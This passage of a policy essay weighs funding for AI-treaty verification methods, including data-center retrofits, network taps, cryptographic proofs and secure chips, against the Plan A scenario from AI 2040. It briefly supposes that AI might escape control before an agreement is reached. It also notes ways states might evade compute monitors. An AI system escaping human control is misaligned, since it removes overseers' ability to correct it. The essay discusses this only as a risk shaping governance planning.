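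Cankaya has something like the second case in mind. The draft opens by arguing that planning under tight timelines requires strategic bets, and that people who hedge too much will struggle. It blames the field's slow progress partly on the lack of a shared vision and a shortage of people. The field is short of people. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which brought together about 40 people. *AViD Workshop 2026* counted more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, though their work ranged from formal verification to power sensors. A field of this size can't staff several complete monitoring systems.

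But the people aren't interchangeable. A cryptographer who works on proofs would be of limited help in testing fiber splitters, and a chip designer would need time to learn either job. Moving everyone onto retrofits would therefore not make retrofits ready much sooner, so some hedging would delay them less than it seems. The case for concentrating is stronger within each specialty. For example, it makes sense for the engineers building taps to agree on one design.

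How much readiness a project adds also depends on whether others would fund it anyway. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes developers checking systems they control from outsiders checking a system someone else operates. The outsiders face every problem the developer does and a few more. Companies will pay to check their own systems, but few customers will pay for a network tap that both the Chinese and US governments accept. Public or charitable money probably adds more readiness per dollar if spent on the tap, even if the tap is technically less interesting.

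A demonstration tap would also cost far less than Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG program. Dividing each method's value by its cost would favor cheap demonstrations under almost any timeline, at least until they were done.

### Time that an early agreement buys

The calculation so far treats the two programs as competing, but each can also benefit the other. If an agreement signed in 2028 holds, researchers have more time to finish the methods that were not ready for it.

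Suppose that, with funding, retrofits are ready for an early window 60% of the time, and that an agreement relying on them has an even chance of lasting until 2035. By then proofs and new chips are ready with a 90% chance if someone has funded them and a 50% chance if not. Moving the agreement onto them is worth another 2. Under short timelines, retrofit funding gains:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.216

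The 0.6 is the chance of an early window, the 0.4 is the readiness the money adds, and the 0.5 is the chance that the agreement lasts. This raises the total for retrofits from 0.335 to 0.551. Funding for proofs and new chips gains:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.144

The second 0.6 is the chance that retrofits are ready, and 0.4 is the difference between 90% and 50%. The total for proofs and new chips rises from 0.284 to 0.428.

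Both totals assume that the funder, or someone else, also pays for the other program. Without money for proofs and new chips, the retrofit total would be 0.455, because the agreement would more often reach 2035 with no better method to switch to. Without money for retrofits, the total for proofs and new chips would be 0.332. Each program therefore makes the other worth about 0.1 more. Counting the time gained also lowers the confidence in short timelines needed to justify choosing retrofits from 91% to about 80%.

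An even chance of lasting until 2035 is a guess, but the record of arms control doesn't contradict it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that the START treaties held for about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project gives its own proposed agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

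The slowdown also has to last long enough to be useful. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer hopes that one year might be enough to get stronger security into the chips, but this looks optimistic beside Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Two years might produce better firmware, sealed cases or network cards, which engineers can change without making a new chip, but the new chips would probably still be in design. A one-year agreement helps the longer-term research only if governments extend it.

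### Plan A as a schedule for research

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most complete account of how an early agreement could lead to the later methods. It sets out its proposal, Plan A, year by year. Its six authors call it a recommendation, and they wrote it as a scenario to expose steps that sound reasonable in the abstract but fail when someone tries to describe them happening. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement.

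*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the American government, alarmed by several incidents, proposes a deal to China in 2029. China agrees partly because it shares the fear and partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. In the first steps of the deal, each country declares its computing power, and the world stops all new training runs, probably by letting data centers run only inference. Both governments also make the chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and move existing chips into data centers that the other side can audit.

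After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights secret because a hidden project could use them to catch up. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace.

| Period | What happens in Plan A | What verifiers need |
|---|---|---|
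| 2029 | The deal; a pause in training | A chip inventory and proof that data centers run only inference |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes, at a controlled pace | Evidence of what each training run does |
| Mid-2030s | A second pause, at about the level of the best human experts | Evidence that nobody trains past the ceiling |
| About 2040 | Humans trust AI systems with some final decisions; superintelligence follows | Checks that hold after a decade of better chips and algorithms |

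The right-hand column is an inference from the plan's steps, and it shows why the plan needs more than retrofits. The 2029 pause relies on methods that could be ready by then. Restarting training requires checks on training, which are much less developed, and a safe second pause depends on detecting even quite small violations. Funding only the 2029 step would leave the plan without the tools it needs in the 2030s.

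The methods the plan needs also depend on how much companies disclose. When companies publish their algorithms, the sealed rooms hold fewer secrets, so a small leak does less harm. But *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that data centers serving customers would stay private. An agreement with less transparency than Plan A would need zero-knowledge proofs sooner, because inspectors would have to check more work they weren't allowed to see.

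If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the computing built under it. China would put its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. These locations are meant to let each country seize the other's machines, so that the owner would rather destroy them than lose them. Friedman thinks this could encourage a government to strike first or to destroy valuable equipment during a false alarm. Remote kill switches are another option, but they would also need the tamper protection that today's chips lack.

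Friedman's strongest complaint is that the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a big American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better monitoring can't settle how the two sides divide the benefits. Friedman also reports that the scenario's writers give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that by the project's own assessment much of the core work on inspection, leak prevention and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to equipment covering around 99% of the world's AI computing.

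The plan's verification research could have a better chance of being useful than the 3–15% chance given for the whole plan, because the same taps and inventories could serve a narrower agreement. Friedman rejects the plan but still calls verification research a sensible investment. The summary says the authors accept that slow research would make Plan A riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but would still prefer the plan to the alternatives.

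### Starting with the data centers off

A staged plan can also begin with a data center shutdown, which inspectors and satellites could already verify. Retrofits would then let the data centers reopen for inference, and proofs and new hardware would later allow some training. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, which also has a staged version, would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and keep today's AI services available.

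Plan A needs working retrofits when the deal begins, because the world pauses by limiting data centers to inference. A plan that begins with a shutdown can start without them, but data centers stay closed until the retrofits are ready. Companies and customers would press their governments to leave the agreement, so late retrofits could still end it. Starting with a shutdown therefore removes the danger of missing the window for a deal, but it creates a new deadline for the retrofits, perhaps a tighter one.

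The later change, from taps and sealed rooms to proofs, is easier to plan for. The verifier could run the old and new methods on the same sample of records for a year. If a check in the sealed room exposed a false record that the proof system had passed, engineers would know that the proof system had a gap. A false record caught only by the proof system would point to a fault in the room. Neither side would have to trust the new method before it had a track record. This is a reason to keep developing proofs even if an early agreement relies on sealed rooms.

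Limiting chips instead of algorithms would change the research order again. *Additional research for Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published a day after the scenario, mentions a version of the plan that limits chips and calls it easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply could, in many futures, gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Verifiers would rely mostly on factory records, chip inventories and intelligence, and would seldom have to judge what a program does. A funder expecting such an agreement would spend less on recomputation and more on counting chips.

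### Coarse tools or exact ones

Researchers who agree that an early window deserves priority disagree about how exact the first tools should be. Cankaya expects coarse measures, such as a company's split between training and inference, to be inadequate against covert work because they reveal too little about which models ran and for what purpose. In the draft, Cankaya therefore calls for evidence that identifies every calculation a model performs. The equipment that collects it should be something inspectors could install in weeks or months, and would ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors.

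A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, argued that this is too ambitious for now and that the field should first build tools that are "near-term, broad and coarse". Cloud companies already record power use and other operating data, which software could use to label a job as training, inference or possible training. A label of possible training would trigger an inspection, so it would not have to be conclusive. The reader disclosed having applied to join a related research project, but the proposal is sensible because it costs little and uses existing data. It would be weakest against a state that disguises its workloads, so it is better suited to overseeing companies under national law than to checking rival governments.

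Clymer, by contrast, would concentrate on making three retrofit checks accurate enough to slow training: memory wipes, recomputation, and confirming that declared work accounts for nearly all of a data center's computing. Each has a numerical target, so funders can measure a project's progress. Scher and Thiergart also describe limits on the cables between chips, and checks that use AI, as underexplored or particularly promising.

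The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, from on-chip security to whistleblowers, offer protection if any of these judgments is wrong. A state that fooled the network taps would still have to keep its employees quiet. Funders therefore have reason not to spend everything on the most sophisticated layer, since the weaker ones are cheap and some could start now.

### Who wants hardware work to start early

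Some supporters of retrofits also argue for long-horizon work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) applies Petrie and Aarne's case for an early start on chips to buildings as well. Operators would link statements from their chips with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, and show this evidence to outside auditors. An owner can install such a system more cheaply during construction than after customers have moved in. Many of the data centers that a 2029 agreement would cover are not yet finished, so this work belongs somewhere between retrofits and new chips.

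Harack and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can shape which agreements are politically possible later, since political feasibility can depend on verification. If they are right, the funding calculation understates the value of both programs, because it treats the chance of a window for agreement as fixed. But the effect is limited because, as Friedman objects, better tools can remove mistrust as an obstacle but can't make two governments want the same bargain. The nuclear record fits both claims, since research widened the range of agreements the superpowers could reach but did not bring about a full test ban.

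Kokotajlo's advice is closest to a plan for the next two years. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, asks hardware engineers to build verification devices, kits that restrict data centers to inference, and auditing tools that protect privacy. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If it does, domestic regulators would be the first to use these tools. They can rely on courts as well as devices, and rival governments could watch the tools work before accepting them.

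IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Chinese and Western researchers explored the possibilities and limits of such cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), so there is at least some interest on both sides. Joint trials are unlikely to speed up the engineering much, but they would show early whether either side objects to a device for reasons that engineers had not considered.

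Some preparations are worth making under any timeline. Cankaya points out that factories give every modern processor a unique identifying number. If TSMC published a cryptographic commitment to its list of these numbers, investigators could later check a captured or declared chip against a list that nobody had altered. This might help against smuggling now and against hidden data centers later. Amodo describes Lucid's research as building "optionality" for a moment that has not yet come. The word is apt if funders consider what each option costs. Publishing a commitment costs almost nothing, but redesigning a chip costs a great deal, so keeping every option open is a poor rule.

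### If the agreement comes too late for any method

Someone with very short timelines can object that the calculation gives too much weight to 2030 and 2035. If an agreement after 2028 would be worthless because AI had already escaped control, retrofits would be worth 0.24 under the short timelines, while proofs and new chips would be worth 0.024. Funding proofs and new chips would then be a mistake. But retrofits probably wouldn't be ready in time either, because they take a year or two to develop and, at the scale of today's data centers, much of a year to install. The preparations most likely to matter would then be lists of data centers, trained inspectors, and agreed rules for switching machines off.

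Kokotajlo expects the decision to fall to a president in 2028 or 2029, which leaves some time. Replying in the discussion of its research list, the AI Futures Project says a deal may be easier to get later, because political will is likely to grow as AI changes more of the world. But it says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI can do most of the coding in AI research. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point, and the group would prefer it earlier.

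According to an 80% interval that a commenter quoted from the plan, a Chinese effort to divert chips that started a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence. The same amount of hidden computing would be far more dangerous if the available algorithms were already close to superhuman. The group says its members still disagree about this analysis and that more work could improve it considerably. For a funder with short timelines, a better estimate of hidden computing might be more useful than a better tap, because it would show how accurate the tap has to be.

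### If weak checks do harm

An early agreement could also make later ones harder to reach. If the monitors raised many false alarms, or missed a violation that later became public, governments might conclude that verification doesn't work. If the agreement held, they might consider the problem solved and leave weak rules in place for decades, as they did with underground tests after the 1963 test ban.

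Building more data centers during an agreement creates a further danger, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly redirect that computing power to AI research, and the resulting race might be faster than the one the agreement prevented. Plan A allows the build-up because it treats hidden projects catching up as the greater danger, and it relies on destroying the machines if the deal fails. If governments doubted that they would destroy them, limiting the number of chips would be safer.

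In the funding calculation, funding retrofits under short timelines adds a 12% chance of an early agreement that then fails before 2035 (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5). Each collapse would have to do damage of 1.8, nearly the whole value of moving an agreement onto proofs and new chips, to cancel the 0.216 gained from buying time. A collapse that damaged relations for a few years probably wouldn't be that bad, but one that released a large stock of idle chips into a race might be.

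Friedman's remedy is to start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back, along with outside help in resolving disputes and a notice period for withdrawal. Setting in advance when the first monitors will be replaced would also help against lock-in. A treaty could specify, for example, that proofs will replace taps once independent attackers have failed to forge a proof for two years. That would give researchers a target. It would also keep the first system from becoming permanent by default, because the parties would have to postpone the change openly.

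### If AI research speeds up

Faster AI research would help proofs much more than other verification methods, because AI systems can't make a factory finish a batch of chips overnight or persuade a foreign government that an inspector is not a spy.

Faster research would help cheaters too. It could produce training methods that fit under a traffic cap, and Clymer notes that developers might also learn a lot by training many small models, each on a single rack. If an agreement began during an intelligence explosion, Clymer writes, "all bets are off", though limits on communication might still slow research considerably. Relying on automated research to make verification work therefore assumes that the defenders' problems are easier than the cheaters', which nobody has tested.

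A commenter on the announcement of Plan A took this worry further. If researchers found an algorithm that could make superhuman AI on modest hardware, monitoring the world's giant data centers would no longer prevent its development. The commenter wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, but the plan's authors feared that this would harm public debate. A second commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm and could run it in secret. More funding for taps, proofs or chips would not solve this problem. It is a reason to reach an agreement before such an algorithm exists and to slow the search for it.

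Funders who expect fast AI progress might therefore leave more of the work on cheaper proofs to AI systems, after paying people to state precisely what the proofs should show, and spend the savings on tasks that AI can't speed up. Chip designs, building standards, trained inspectors and joint trials all take months or years. Some of these are part of the slowest methods and would not be ready for an agreement in 2028. But if that agreement gave engineers five more years, those who had started in 2027 would be much further along than those who had waited for the agreement.
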